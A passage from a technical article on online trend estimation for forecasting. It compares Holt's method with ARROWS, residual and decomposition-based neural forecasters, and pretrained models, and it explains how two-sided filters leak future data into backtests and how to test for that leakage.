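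Simple exponential smoothing shows where the loss comes from. Suppose the trend is flat except for a single jump of three noise standard deviations, halfway through 10,000 observations. A fixed $\alpha$ has to trade noise against slow recovery from the jump. If $\sigma$ is the noise's standard deviation, the total squared error is about

$$\frac{n\alpha\sigma^2+9\sigma^2/\alpha}{2-\alpha}.$$

The best compromise is $\alpha=0.03$, with a total of about $305\sigma^2$. With four times as many observations, the best total doubles, as the $n^{1/2}$ rule predicts. A forecaster who averaged all observations and started a new average right after the jump would have a total of about $27\sigma^2$, which would barely grow as the series got longer. In practice the forecaster has to detect the jump first, and each step of delay adds about $9\sigma^2$.

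Baby and Wang designed an algorithm called ARROWS that restarts in this way. It predicts the average of the observations since the last restart. After each new observation, it compares averages over neighbouring blocks of data, discards differences small enough to be noise, and uses the rest to estimate how far the trend has moved. If the estimated movement is too large, it restarts the average. Its total error grows at the best possible rate, and processing the whole series takes time of order $n\log n$.

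ARROWS assumes that the forecaster knows the length of the series and the noise level in advance, and that the noise is independent from step to step. More importantly, it predicts a constant level between restarts. On a steady ramp, its average falls behind until it restarts, while Holt's method follows the ramp without error. *Adaptive Online Estimation of Piecewise Polynomial Trends* (Baby and Wang, 2020) covers trends made of straight or curved pieces.

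Fixed weights are less of a disadvantage when a trend bends but doesn't jump. The offline results from the first section imply that the total error of a linear method then grows at least like $n^{1/4}$, compared with $n^{1/5}$ for the L1 filter. Ignoring constants, the ratio at 10,000 observations is about 1.6, compared with 4.6 for trends that can jump. The theory is therefore a strong reason to add a rule for restarting Holt's method after a jump, but a weaker reason to replace the method on a series whose slope changes from time to time.

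### When to choose another method

The studies above mostly compare each method with the filter it modifies or with other alternatives, so this guide is based partly on how the methods work.

| Method | Delay | Work per observation | Better than Holt when |
|---|---|---|---|
| HP filter with added forecasts | None | A new fit | Good outside forecasts exist and the trend itself is of interest |
| Delayed HP filter | $k$ steps | $k$ extra multiplications | The decision can wait |
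| L1 filter with end restrictions | Slow to show a new turn | A new optimisation | Data arrive slowly and the past dates of sharp turns matter |
| OnlineSTL | Lags after a turn | One pass over the window | There are several long seasonal cycles |
| OneShotSTL | Not measured separately | Fixed | Season length is known and stable, and speed is essential |
| Hamilton's regression, used as a forecast | None | One weighted sum | One horizon matters and past errors favour it |
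| ARROWS | Until it detects a jump | Grows slowly | The level is flat between jumps |

None of these conditions holds for a single series with a changing slope, no outside forecasts and a decision to make now, so Holt's method, with damping for longer horizons, remains the sensible first choice. If one does hold, the forecaster can run the alternative alongside Holt's method and switch only if its forecasts prove more accurate.

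## How errors in the trend reach the forecasting model

A forecast that extends the trend inherits the errors in both the level and the slope. If the estimated level is too high by $\varepsilon_\ell$, the estimated slope is too high by $\varepsilon_b$, and the true slope does not change, the trend forecast $h$ steps ahead is too high by

$$\varepsilon_\ell+h\,\varepsilon_b .$$

In Holt's method, the errors in the level and the trend tend to have the same sign, because each forecast error moves both estimates in the same direction. On a straight trend with independent noise and $\alpha=\beta=0.5$, their correlation is 0.67. The table gives the standard error of the trend forecast for $\alpha=0.5$, in multiples of the noise's standard deviation.

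| Steps ahead | $\beta=0.5$ | $\beta=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 0.87 |
| 12 | 4.1 | 1.3 |
| 24 | 7.7 | 2.0 |

With $\beta=0.5$, the slope contributes more error than the level from the third step on.

### Subtracting the trend and forecasting the rest

Using a residual model splits the forecast into two stages, so an error in the trend distorts both the model's inputs (past residuals) and its target (future residuals).

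Write $\Delta_t=\hat\tau_t-\tau_t$ for the trend error and $r_t=y_t-\tau_t$ for the true residual. The estimated residual is $r_t-\Delta_t$. If the residual model $f$ turns the last $L$ residuals into predictions for the next $H$ steps, the errors of the final forecast are

$$\bigl[r_{\text{future}}-f(r_{\text{past}})\bigr]-\Delta_{\text{future}}+\bigl[f(r_{\text{past}})-f(r_{\text{past}}-\Delta_{\text{past}})\bigr].$$

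The first bracket is the error the same model would make with the true trend. The middle term is the error in the estimated trend that the forecaster adds back, and the last bracket is the change in the model's output caused by distorted inputs.

Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *HopFormer*, turn this into a bound. Let $R$ be the expected squared error summed over the $H$ steps, $R_0$ the same quantity with the true trend, and $d$ the root-mean-square trend error. Let $K$ be the model's sensitivity to its inputs: if the inputs change by some amount, measured as the square root of the sum of squared changes, the outputs change by at most $K$ times that amount. Then

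$$\sqrt{R}\;\le\;\sqrt{R_0}+\bigl(\sqrt H+K\sqrt L\bigr)\,d .$$

The proof applies the triangle inequality to the three terms above. The $H$ future trend errors have an expected sum of squares of $Hd^2$, which gives $\sqrt H\,d$. The $L$ past errors give $\sqrt L\,d$, and the model can magnify them by a factor of up to $K$.

Forecasting one day of hourly data from four days of history gives $H=24$ and $L=96$. If $d=0.1$ and $K=1$, the extra term is $(4.90+9.80)\times0.1=1.47$, two-thirds of which comes from the inputs. With $K=0.1$ it is 0.59, mostly from the trend added back. Dividing by $\sqrt{24}$ converts these totals to root-mean-square error, which rises by at most 0.30 for $K=1$ and 0.12 for $K=0.1$.

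Three simple models show how $K$ varies. A model that repeats the last 24 residuals has $K=1$. One that predicts the average of all 96 residuals at every step has $K=0.5$, and one that repeats the latest residual 24 times has $K=4.9$. Models that rely on a few recent values are the most sensitive to errors in those values.

#### Applying the bound to Holt's method

HopFormer predicts its "trend" from covariates, which are outside variables such as promotions, weather or calendar dates, rather than estimating a smooth path from the series. The forecaster supplies the covariates' future values, so the trend stage does not have to extend a slope. The bound also assumes that the data are stationary, meaning their statistical behaviour does not change over time, so the typical trend error is the same throughout the history and the horizon.

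Holt's error grows with the horizon, so $\sqrt H\,d$ is too small. The same proof works with $\sqrt{d_1^2+\dots+d_H^2}$ in its place, where $d_h$ is the root-mean-square error of the trend forecast $h$ steps ahead. If the trend is straight, the noise is independent, and the level error is again 0.1, the term for the future trend over 24 steps rises from 0.49 to 3.4 with $\alpha=\beta=0.5$, and to 1.1 with $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=0.1$.

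Adding the input term for $K=1$ gives totals of 4.4 and 2.1. Making the residual model ten times less sensitive would reduce the first total only to 3.5. At this horizon, a steadier slope therefore helps more than a less sensitive residual model, as long as the trend does not turn. Damping the slope also limits how much the error grows.

### What subtracting the trend achieved in HopFormer

HopFormer's first stage fits eight regression models to the covariates. It then averages the predictions from all 256 possible subsets of these models, giving more weight to small subsets and to those that predicted well. The second stage adapts Chronos-Bolt, a forecasting network that Amazon trained on many other series, to the residuals. The key comparison is with the same network adapted directly to the original series.

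The table gives the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), which is the mean absolute error divided by that of a seasonal naive forecast on the training data. A seasonal naive forecast repeats the value from one season earlier.

| Data | Trend stage alone | Network on original series | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity prices | 1.300 | 0.528 | 0.524 |
| Synthetic sales 1 | 0.800 | 0.389 | 0.474 |
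| Synthetic sales 2 | 0.604 | 0.209 | 0.313 |
| Synthetic electricity demand | 0.474 | 0.608 | 0.175 |
| Rossmann store sales | 0.686 | 0.748 | 0.784 |
| Favorita grocery sales | 4.344 | 1.682 | 1.743 |

Subtracting the trend first reduced the error on synthetic electricity demand by 71 percent, but direct adaptation did better on four of the six datasets. Three of those four gains passed all of Zhang and colleagues' statistical checks, but the small gain on electricity prices did not.

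The electricity demand test was unusually favourable to the two-stage design because the models received the actual future weather, which no live forecaster has, and the target contained no final random noise. However, direct adaptation performed best on both synthetic sales datasets, which also included true future covariates. On the Rossmann data, the trend stage did best alone, and adding the residual forecast raised the error from 0.686 to 0.784.

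The gain on electricity demand came from information the network did not otherwise have. Holt's method adds no such information, because it computes the trend from the same history that the network receives. Subtracting that trend may still help a small residual model that works best on a series with a fixed mean. A network that already handles trends has less to gain, so a forecaster should compare the two-stage version with the same model on the original series.

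### Errors that a residual model can learn to offset

The bound covers the worst case, in which the three error terms reinforce one another, but they can also cancel. Suppose the trend estimate is too high by 0.1 at every date, past and future, and the residual model predicts the average past residual. Every estimated residual is then too low by 0.1, and so is the model's prediction. Adding back the trend estimate, which is too high by 0.1, gives the same forecast as the true trend would, although the bound allows an extra error of 0.2 per step.

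More generally, a model can learn to offset a trend error that follows the same pattern in training and in live use, if the pattern can be inferred from the inputs. In the earlier example of sales that grow by 100 units a month, simple exponential smoothing with $\alpha=0.2$ leaves residuals that average 400 units. A model fitted to these residuals learns to predict the 400 units that the trend estimate misses, without a separate correction for lag.

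If growth slows to 50 units a month, the lag shrinks towards 200, so a fixed correction of 400 becomes too large. A model that takes recent residuals as inputs can adjust, because their average falls too.

The residual model should be trained to predict the future observation minus the trend as extended from the forecast origin. In a live forecast $h$ steps ahead, simple smoothing supplies only the level at the origin, so this target is $y_{t+h}-\ell_t$. In the sales example it is 900 units for $h=5$, made up of 400 units of lag and 500 of growth. If the model is instead trained to forecast later values of the residual series $y_t-\ell_t$, its targets average 400 at every horizon, because the level keeps rising too. Adding 400 to the level at the origin then gives a forecast that is 500 units too low at $h=5$.

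Errors after the trend turns are harder for the forecasting model to learn. A model trained on many turns could learn to correct the slope when Holt's one-step errors keep the same sign. A single short series has too few turns for this, and the random part of the trend error has no pattern to learn.

### Training on one kind of trend and forecasting with another

A forecaster may remove the trend from the whole history with a two-sided filter and train the residual model on what remains, but live forecasts have to use a one-sided estimate. The model cannot learn to offset the errors of the one-sided estimate because they are absent from its training data.

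On a series that rises by 2 per step, a centred average of nine observations has no lag, so the training residuals average zero. A trailing average of nine observations is 8 units too low, so the live residuals average 8. If the model has learnt from the training data that deviations from the trend halve at every step, it treats the 8 units as such a deviation and predicts residuals of 4, 2 and 1 for the next three steps. But even if the trend is extended with the correct slope, it stays 8 units too low, so the final forecasts are too low by 4, 6 and 7. If the training residuals had also come from the trailing average, the model could have learnt to predict a constant residual of 8.

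The second fault of two-sided training residuals is that they contain future observations. Suppose a series is pure independent noise with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, so that no method can predict it. An analyst subtracts a centred three-point average, which leaves the residual

$$\hat r_t=\frac{2y_t-y_{t-1}-y_{t+1}}{3},$$

and fits a regression that predicts $y_{t+1}$ from $\hat r_t$. The residual contains $-y_{t+1}/3$, so the regression finds a coefficient of $-0.5$ and appears to explain a sixth of the variance. Its mean squared error on these data is $0.83\sigma^2$.

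For a live forecast, the analyst must instead subtract the average of the latest three observations. The new residual is unrelated to $y_{t+1}$, so multiplying it by $-0.5$ only adds noise. The mean squared error is $1.17\sigma^2$, worse than the $\sigma^2$ from always predicting zero. A test on the two-sided residuals would still give the lower figure.

This mismatch can be large in real data. In the study of US output gaps described earlier, a residual model trained on the Hodrick-Prescott filter's final gaps would often have received live inputs with the wrong sign.

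Regression trends can create a milder version of the problem. For a straight line fitted to 20 observations with independent noise, the average squared residual on those dates is $0.90\sigma^2$, while the expected squared error at the next date is $1.22\sigma^2$. A model trained on the fitted residuals therefore receives larger ones, on average, in live use. HopFormer's experiments used the same period to fit the trend stage and to train the forecasting model on its residuals. The paper's main guarantee covers a different version, which fits the two stages on separate periods.

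The remedy is to rebuild each training example as it would have looked at its forecast origin. Holt's method makes this easy because it never revises past levels and slopes. The forecaster runs it once through the history, stores the level and slope at every date, and extends them from each origin to form the targets. A two-sided filter needs a separate run for each origin.

Nguyen and Ho (2025), in *rfBLT*, use one-sided smoothing in a related way. Their model predicts the rate of change of a series. They first smooth this rate by averaging the current and earlier changes. Their software also offers other smoothers, including splines. A spline fitted to the whole history would let later changes affect earlier values in the training data.

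### Trend extraction inside neural forecasters

Many neural forecasters split each input window into a trend and a remainder before processing them. Autoformer, FEDformer and DLinear, published between 2021 and 2023, do this with a centred moving average. Near the edges of the window, the average needs values from outside it, so these models pad the window by repeating its first and last values. Stitsyuk and Choi (2024) argue in *xPatch* that this padding biases the trend towards those two values.

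When a centered average of 25 values is padded with 12 copies of the last observation, the newest trend value uses that observation 13 times, giving it a weight of 52 percent. The noise in the newest trend value is 54 percent of that in one observation, compared with 20 percent in the middle of the window. The newest value is also biased on a rising series, where it lags by 3.1 steps. The padded average is inefficient at the end of the window, because an exponential average with the same lag has only 37 percent of the noise in one observation, and one with the same noise as the padded average lags by only 1.2 steps.

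xPatch replaces the padded average with simple exponential smoothing. It sends the smoothed series through a linear network and the remainder through a nonlinear one, then combines the outputs. Stitsyuk and Choi compared it with nine other models on ten datasets, using the same input length for every model on a given dataset. It had the lowest mean squared error on six of them, and its error was about 2.5 percent lower than that of CARD, a strong competitor. But xPatch also had a new network design, a new training loss and a new learning schedule, so these results do not show how much the exponential average contributed.

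The padding bias probably contributes only modestly to forecast error. These models compute the trend separately for each window and use no data beyond its end, both in training and in live use, so the network can learn to offset the bias. The trend and the remainder also add up to the original window, so the split loses no information.

For DLinear we can show this exactly. The padded average multiplies the input $x$ by a fixed matrix $T$. DLinear applies one matrix of weights to the trend and another to the remainder, and adds the results:

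$$W_1Tx+W_2(x-Tx).$$

Setting $W_1=W_2=W$ in DLinear gives $Wx$. The decomposition may make training easier, but a single matrix applied to the original window can produce every forecast that DLinear can.

Panta, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Seasonal Trend Decomposition for Enhanced Time Series Forecasting*, compared the padded average with two more elaborate decompositions, a learned mixture of several averages and a method based on frequencies. The mixture was about as accurate as the padded average. The frequency method was slightly better in some weather and river tests, but on one set of electricity transformer data, with a horizon of 720 steps, it raised the mean squared error of their main model from 0.43 to 1.12. They also reduced the errors of four existing models by about 10 percent on average by processing the trend and the remainder separately and normalising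 only the trend. Since they changed the normalisation too, this gain does not come from the decomposition alone.

Exponential smoothing had its best-known success in a neural forecaster in 2018, when Slawek Smyl's ES-RNN won M4, a forecasting competition with 100,000 series. ES-RNN computes a level and seasonal effects by exponential smoothing, but replaces Holt's slope with a recurrent neural network, which processes a series step by step. Smyl fitted each series' smoothing parameters together with the network's weights. The level at the end of each input window depends only on earlier data, so the network trains on the same kind of input it receives live.

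### Exponential smoothing against pretrained forecasters

The strongest competitors today are pretrained forecasters, neural networks that learn from a large collection of series and then forecast a new one from its history without further fitting. Benchmarks usually compare them with AutoETS, a program that chooses among exponential smoothing models with and without a slope, damping and seasonality. The results therefore apply to the whole family, not to Holt's method alone.

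The pretrained models do better on the broad benchmarks. *fev-bench* (2025) contains 100 forecasting tasks and gives each method a skill score, the average percentage by which the method reduces the error of a seasonal naive forecast. For point forecasts, Amazon's Chronos-2 scored 35.5 percent and the best combination of statistical models scored 16.4 percent. Many of the tasks include covariates, which the statistical models cannot use. Covariates explain only part of the gap, since the older Chronos-Bolt does not use them either and scored 26.5 percent.

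AutoETS alone did worse. Ansari, Shchur and colleagues (2026) report in *Chronos-2* that AutoETS's probabilistic forecasts had a skill of −26.8 percent on the same tasks, which means they were worse than the seasonal naive forecasts. Exponential smoothing still contributed to Chronos-2, whose training data include artificial series from randomly generated exponential smoothing models.

Results vary considerably between series. *When Do Foundation Models Pay Off* (Jerome and Simon, 2026) compared six pretrained models with four classical methods on 30 datasets. The best pretrained model beat the best classical method on 18 of them, even when the classical methods had all the training data. Exponential smoothing was the best classical method on six datasets, and it also beat every pretrained model on three of these (hospital data, US macroeconomic data and river flow).

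On six datasets, a classical method needed at most 5 percent of the training data to overtake the pretrained models. Most of these series were smooth and persistent, changing little from step to step compared with their overall variation. Simple extrapolation is hard to beat on such series, but Jerome and Simon noticed the pattern only after seeing the results and call for a test on new data.

#### TimesFM-3

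*Foundation or Formula* (Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory, 2026) tested a newer model, TimesFM-3, which Google released in August 2026. One test used 1,000 monthly series from the M4 competition and gave each method either the full history of a series or only the latest part. The table shows the MASE over 18 months. The combination averages AutoETS with two other classical methods.

| Months of history | AutoETS | Classical combination | TimesFM-3 | Chronos-2 |
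|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 1.129 | 1.096 | 1.046 | 1.087 |
| 48 | 0.996 | 0.955 | 0.961 | 0.952 |
| 96 | 0.995 | 0.947 | 0.942 | 0.935 |
| All (median 281) | 0.966 | 0.929 | 0.929 | 0.917 |

With the full history, AutoETS has an error 4 percent higher than TimesFM-3's. Averaging AutoETS with the other two methods removes the difference. The pretrained models may have an unfair advantage, because nobody can rule out that they trained on some of these series. On M4's accuracy measure, where a simple benchmark scores 1 and lower is better, ES-RNN, the 2018 winner, which was built for this kind of data, scored 0.848 on the same sample. That is slightly better than the 0.862 of TimesFM-3, a model from 2026. AutoETS scored 0.900.

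With short histories, AutoETS's main weakness is its choice of model. Ebrahim and colleagues simulated series from a seasonal exponential smoothing process, so AutoETS had a correct model among its options. With only 24 months of data, it never selected a seasonal model, and its MASE was 3.03, compared with 1.15 for TimesFM-3 and 1.14 for a seasonal naive forecast. A forecaster who knows that monthly sales peak every December should specify a seasonal model instead of leaving the choice to AutoETS.

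To rule out memorised answers, Ebrahim and colleagues also forecast 101 US macroeconomic series for January 2025 to June 2026, a period after the documented training data of TimesFM-3. The model's accuracy did not differ significantly from that of the classical methods. Its average error (MASE 0.607) was higher than that of the best classical method, an automatic ARIMA procedure (0.540), partly because it extended a few recent movements much too far, including the 2024 cuts in short-term interest rates.

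Pretrained models can therefore make the same kind of trend error as Holt's method. TimesFM-3 removes a straight line from strongly trending inputs before processing them. In another simulation, the series rose along an S-shaped curve and levelled off near 200 before the forecasts began. The average TimesFM-3 forecast fell to 128 after 48 steps, while the series stayed flat. Chronos-2 and an earlier version of TimesFM also forecast a decline. Over the 48 steps, TimesFM-3 had a MASE of 8.37, against 1.11 for repeating the last value. Ebrahim and colleagues could not establish the cause.

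#### Use on a live stream

These benchmarks are of little use for judging how methods handle fast streams. In *fev-bench*, Chronos-2 took 0.8 seconds per 100 series on a graphics processor, compared with 147 seconds for the statistical combination. But the 147 seconds include choosing and fitting the statistical models, and updating a Holt model that is already running takes only a few arithmetic operations. If a sensor sends a thousand readings a second, Chronos-2 at its benchmark speed could not produce a new forecast for every reading, while Holt's method could. Licences can matter too, since Google permits only non-commercial use of TimesFM-3's weights.

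Forecasters still use Holt's method inside larger systems. *FACTS-MAS* (2026) describes a forecasting system that combines several kinds of evidence. For housing data, the component that handles past values uses Holt's method to forecast four weeks ahead and a damped trend for eight and thirteen weeks, with an earlier version of TimesFM as a baseline.

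## Testing the forecast without using future data

A backtest replays past forecast origins and scores each forecast against what followed. It is a fair guide to live accuracy only if no forecast uses information from after its origin. Using later information is called leakage, and a two-sided trend easily causes it. The common mistake is to filter the whole series once and then split the result into training and test parts. Every trend value before the split then depends on observations after the split, most strongly near the split. In the test part, the trend at each origin depends on the observations the model has to forecast.

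### How a two-sided trend gives away the future

In the previous section, residuals from a centred three-point average revealed part of the next observation. If a model receives both the series and the average $m_t=(y_{t-1}+y_t+y_{t+1})/3$ up to time $t$, the leak is complete, because the model can calculate

$$y_{t+1}=3m_t-y_t-y_{t-1}.$$

This "forecast" is exact for any series, even one that nobody could predict.

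The Hodrick-Prescott (HP) filter spreads the future over more values. For a date $s$ in the middle of the series, its solution satisfies

$$y_s=\hat\tau_s+\lambda\,(\hat\tau_{s-2}-4\hat\tau_{s-1}+6\hat\tau_s-4\hat\tau_{s+1}+\hat\tau_{s+2}).$$

With $s=t-1$, the only unknown at time $t$ is $\hat\tau_{t+1}$. Solving for it and then setting $s=t$ gives $\hat\tau_{t+2}$. A model given the observations and the full-series trend up to time $t$ can therefore compute the next two trend values exactly, which depend on observations after $t$.

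We can calculate how much this lowers the backtest error when the series is pure independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$. Later observations affect the trend up to $t$ only through two numbers, the level and slope that the filter would estimate at $t+1$ if it ran backwards from the end of the series. That backward run reaches $y_{t+1}$ last and gives it a weight of $\alpha$ in the level. The best linear model then has a mean squared one-step error of $(1-\alpha)^2\sigma^2$ on a long series. For $\lambda=1600$, $\alpha$ is 0.2 and the error is $0.64\sigma^2$, although no forecast made without future data can have an error below $\sigma^2$. In live use the filter has no later data, and the same model has an error of $1.22\sigma^2$. With $\lambda=1$ the backtest error would be only $0.05\sigma^2$, because a more flexible trend depends more heavily on the nearest observations.

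At longer horizons, the main leak is that full-series filters use later data to detect turns early. If a long, steady rise stops in the middle of a series, the two-sided HP slope has already fallen to about half its old value by the date of the turn, while the one-sided slope has not begun to fall. The L1 filter, fitted to the full series, can place a kink at the date of a small change in slope and draw the new slope from there. A backtest would then forecast with the new slope from that date, while a live forecaster would need many more observations to detect the change and would still be using the old slope.

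*Tourist arrival forecasting with game-theoretic social influence weighting and deep learning* (Nikseresht, 2025) proves a general version of this for the empirical wavelet transform, which splits a series into frequency bands. Each band's filter is symmetric, so an observation $j$ steps after $t$ has the same weight as one $j$ steps before $t$, and some of these weights are not zero. The HP weights are also symmetric in the middle of a long series, so the same argument applies there.

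### What leakage does to measured accuracy

Jiang, Wu and Chen (2024), in *Revisiting the Efficacy of Signal Decomposition in AI-based Time Series Prediction*, measured the effect on six physical datasets: wave height, wind speed, humidity, solar radiation, air pressure and temperature. They used three decomposition methods. Empirical mode decomposition separates fast from slow oscillations using local peaks and troughs, the discrete wavelet transform uses short wave-shaped filters, and singular spectrum analysis (SSA) finds patterns that recur across overlapping windows. The main forecasting model, a long short-term memory network (LSTM), processes a series step by step. It predicted the next value from the previous twelve, with or without the components as extra inputs. The researchers repeated each experiment five times.

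The table gives mean squared errors for SSA on five of the datasets. (The published LSTM figure for wave height appears to be a misprint.)

| Data | Repeating the last value | LSTM alone | With SSA of the full series | With SSA of past data only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind speed | 1.66 | 1.54 | 0.004 | 1.83 |
| Humidity | 8.61 | 8.31 | 0.006 | 9.37 |
| Solar radiation | 1.51 | 1.10 | 0.007 | 1.39 |
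| Air pressure | 244 | 189 | 1.5 | 202 |
| Temperature | 0.068 | 0.055 | 0.0008 | 0.070 |

Jiang and colleagues highlight a 91.4 percent reduction in error from decomposing the full wave-height series with SSA. When they decomposed only past data, the gain disappeared for all three methods on every dataset. On the five datasets in the table, the mean squared error was 5 to 60 percent higher than that of the LSTM alone, depending on the method, though they describe the result as slightly worse. On four of the six datasets, all three past-only versions were less accurate than repeating the last value. Two other kinds of neural network, tested with empirical mode decomposition, showed the same pattern.

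Like HP and L1 filters, these decompositions depend on later data, but the amount of leakage can differ. Jiang and colleagues, who forecast only one step ahead, found that the fastest-moving components of empirical mode decomposition caused most of the leakage. A smooth trend should contain less information about the next step. This is consistent with the HP calculation above, where leakage cuts the error by 36 percent for the smoother trend ($\lambda=1600$) and by 95 percent for $\lambda=1$.

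The past-only results may also be somewhat too pessimistic. According to the paper, the training components came from one decomposition of the whole training period, while each test component came from the end of a shortened series. Some of the loss may therefore come from the mismatch between training and live inputs described in the previous section.

### Why splitting first is not enough

Splitting the series first and decomposing each part separately keeps test data out of the training data. *Multi-Horizon Probabilistic Wind Power Forecasting for Mountainous Wind Farms* does this for its training, validation and test blocks. But if a test block is decomposed in one go, its early components still depend on its later observations. In *VMDNet*, Feng, Tao and colleagues (2025) raise this objection to earlier studies of electricity demand that decomposed the data after splitting.

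Decomposing the blocks separately also gives each one its own ends, where the components are unreliable. Zuo, Luo and colleagues (2020), in *Two-stage variational mode decomposition and support vector regression for streamflow forecasting*, studied these boundary effects in 66 years of monthly flow at three stations on China's Wei River. To imitate live forecasting, they added one month at a time to the series and repeated the decomposition. Every test value then came from the end of a series, while most training values came from the middle, so the test components had much larger errors. They improved accuracy by mixing examples from 1999 to 2008, which contained the same kind of end-of-series errors, into the training data, and kept 2009 to 2018 for the final test.

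The best model tested used variational mode decomposition, which splits a series into narrow frequency bands. Its skill score for forecasts one month ahead was 139 percent higher than that of ARIMA, a standard statistical model. The model using SSA scored 136 percent higher than ARIMA, while one using a version of empirical mode decomposition scored 48 percent lower.

The large gains need checking because the procedure may leak future data into the inputs. Zuo and colleagues take each test example from the end of an extended series. If the value to be forecast is for the month just added, the decomposition that produced the inputs already included that value. The best model's score also hardly fell as the forecast horizon grew. Seven months ahead, it was still 132 percent above ARIMA's score for one month ahead, which would be surprising for forecasts based only on past flow.

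### Evidence that past-only decomposition can help

Feng and colleagues avoid leakage by decomposing each 336-hour input window separately. In forecasts of Polish electricity demand 336 hours ahead, removing the decomposition raised the mean squared error by 7.8 percent, from 0.231 to 0.249. The gain depended on the network's design. When they kept the decomposition but removed the parts of the network that treated each component separately, the error rose to 0.287, higher than with no decomposition.

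Nikseresht forecast tourist arrivals in Hong Kong from five markets, one to three months ahead, and applied the wavelet transform only to data up to the date of each forecast. The transform reduced the error in all 30 comparisons, by 3 to 11 percent. The full method's average error one month ahead was 0.3 to 0.7 percent of arrivals, compared with 3 to 8 percent in an earlier study of four of these markets over a different period. This difference is large enough to make an independent check worthwhile.

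*A Novel Method Combines Moving Fronts, Data Decomposition and Deep Learning* (Niyogi, 2023) uses a procedure similar to the one-sided HP filter. It repeats the decomposition each year and keeps only the newest value of each component, so later data never change the stored values. The forecasts explained 90 to 95 percent of the variance of Indian monsoon rainfall, a series with almost no correlation from one year to the next. But the paper does not report how the same network performs without decomposition. Each year's components add up to that year's rainfall, so the result is meaningful only if the inputs stop at the year before the one being forecast.

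Decomposition that uses only past data seems able to reduce errors by several percent in some settings, so an improvement of 90 percent is a reason to check whether future data leaked into the forecast.

### A rolling test

The safest way to prevent leakage is to make the test follow the same steps as live forecasting. At each origin, the program cuts the data, estimates the trend, makes a forecast, scores it and moves on:

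```
for t in origins:
    past       = data available at time t
    parameters = fit(past)        # or keep the last fit
    trend      = estimate(past, parameters)
    forecast   = extend(trend, h)
    error[t]   = y[t + h] - forecast
```

An HP or L1 filter has to re-estimate the trend at each forecast origin, while Holt's method needs only one pass through the history if its parameters stay fixed. If the live system will refit its parameters once a month, the test should also refit them monthly.

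The first line of the loop is easy to get wrong. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) gives the example of a one-day-ahead model that uses a summary of the whole current day. It can't run until midnight, so people who work from nine to five don't get the forecast until the day it covers. Sales reports and official statistics can arrive weeks late, and the test has to include that delay.

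A residual model that makes an $h$-step forecast at origin $t$ must also be trained only on examples with origins no later than $t-h$, because the targets of later examples are not yet observed. Zhang and colleagues keep both the inputs and the targets of HopFormer's training examples inside the training period. In the version of the method that their theory covers, they also leave gaps between the periods used to fit the different stages.

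The same rule applies to every other step that learns from data. In Nikseresht's test protocol, the scaling constants, the boundaries between frequency bands and the network's weights all come from the training period, and any interpolation uses only observations up to the forecast origin. Nikseresht proves that, under these conditions, the value being forecast cannot influence its own forecast.

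*Random vector functional link neural network based ensemble deep learning* (2021) lists other ways to avoid the leak: extending the series with forecasts before decomposing it, decomposing only a moving window of recent data, and a walk-forward version that decomposes a moving window but gives the model only the latest components.

The test should use many forecast origins. Hewamalage and colleagues point out that a single origin gives only one forecast per horizon for each series, and that the result may reflect an unusual period such as the Christmas season. Long horizons need a longer test period, because fewer complete forecasts fit in a given period and their errors overlap.

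### Parameters and starting values

Holt's method leaks future data into its forecasts if the forecaster chooses $\alpha$, $\beta$ or the starting values using the full series, even though the updates themselves use only past data.

For example, the earlier series rises by 2 per step until time 5 and then stays flat. Up to time 5, Holt's method forecasts it perfectly with any $\alpha$ and $\beta$, so the data so far give no reason to choose $\beta=0.5$ over $\beta=0.1$. With $\alpha=0.5$, $\beta=0.5$ fits all ten observations better, but only because they include the turn, which had not happened yet at time 5. Future data can also distort the starting slope. A straight line fitted to all ten observations has a slope of 0.85, although the series starts by rising 2 per step.

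Fitting the parameters on the test data usually lowers the measured error only slightly when the series is stable. If the model is correct, fitting two parameters lowers the average squared error on the same $n$ observations by a fraction of about $2/n$, or 2 percent for 100 observations. The effect is largest when the test period contains a kind of change that is absent from the training period.

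Leakage through parameters can make a backtest look worse. In *Does Training on Future Data Pay?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) distinguish the last date of a forecast's input data from the last date of the data used to train the model. They studied neural networks that forecast stock returns, with a separate version trained on data up to the end of each year. In 18 of 20 comparisons for the US market, versions trained on data from after the forecast origin were less accurate than the version a forecaster could have used at the time. A poor score therefore doesn't prove that a test was free of leakage, and forecasters have to check both dates.

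### The truncation test

Running the whole procedure twice reveals most leaks of future data in a program. The first run uses data only up to a chosen time $t$ and produces a trend and a forecast for that date. The second run uses a longer series. If the values that the backtest uses for time $t$ differ between the runs by more than rounding error, the program is leaking future data.

*Comparative study of rainfall prediction based on different decomposition methods of VMD* compares the components obtained from the first 227 months of rainfall in the Chinese city of Huai'an with those obtained from the first 228. The components differ over the shared 227 months, where they should agree. Zuo and colleagues did the same with 791 and 792 months of river flow and found large differences near the end and extremely small ones elsewhere. The dates to check are therefore those near the end of the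 shorter series.

The test can miss a leak, depending on the data added. In the four-point example, the HP filter would pass if the fourth observation happened to lie on the extended trend line. It is safer to replace everything after $t$ with extreme values, such as a thousand times the usual level, and repeat the check at several dates. Extreme values also help with the L1 filter, whose kinks may not move after a small change.

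The test has to refit $\alpha$ and $\beta$ in both runs, so that a leak will show up as a different level at time $t$. If it keeps them fixed, Holt's method always passes, even when those values were fitted to the full series.

The test misses some leaks. A file of revised statistics contains later information in every row, so cutting it off at $t$ does not recover the data forecasters had then. The test also cannot detect whether an analyst chose $\lambda$ after seeing the results for the test period. The best protection against that is to set aside a final period and score it only once.

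### Which error to measure

Closeness to the two-sided trend of the finished series is usually the wrong score for an online trend used in forecasting. The two-sided trend is itself an estimate that depends on the choice of $\lambda$, and it contains some of the same noise as the online trend. An estimator therefore scores better when it shares the two-sided filter's errors.

Suppose the true trend is flat and the noise is independent with variance $\sigma^2$. One estimator averages the latest two observations and another the latest nine. Judged against a centred three-point average, the two-observation estimator looks better, with a mean squared distance of $0.17\sigma^2$ against $0.30\sigma^2$. But it forecasts worse, with a mean squared error of $1.5\sigma^2$ against $1.11\sigma^2$.

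Forecast error avoids this problem because the target does not depend on any filter. If $f$ is a forecast made at time $t$ and the noise at time $t+h$ is independent of everything known at $t$, then

$$E\bigl[(y_{t+h}-f)^2\bigr]=E\bigl[(\tau_{t+h}-f)^2\bigr]+\sigma^2 .$$

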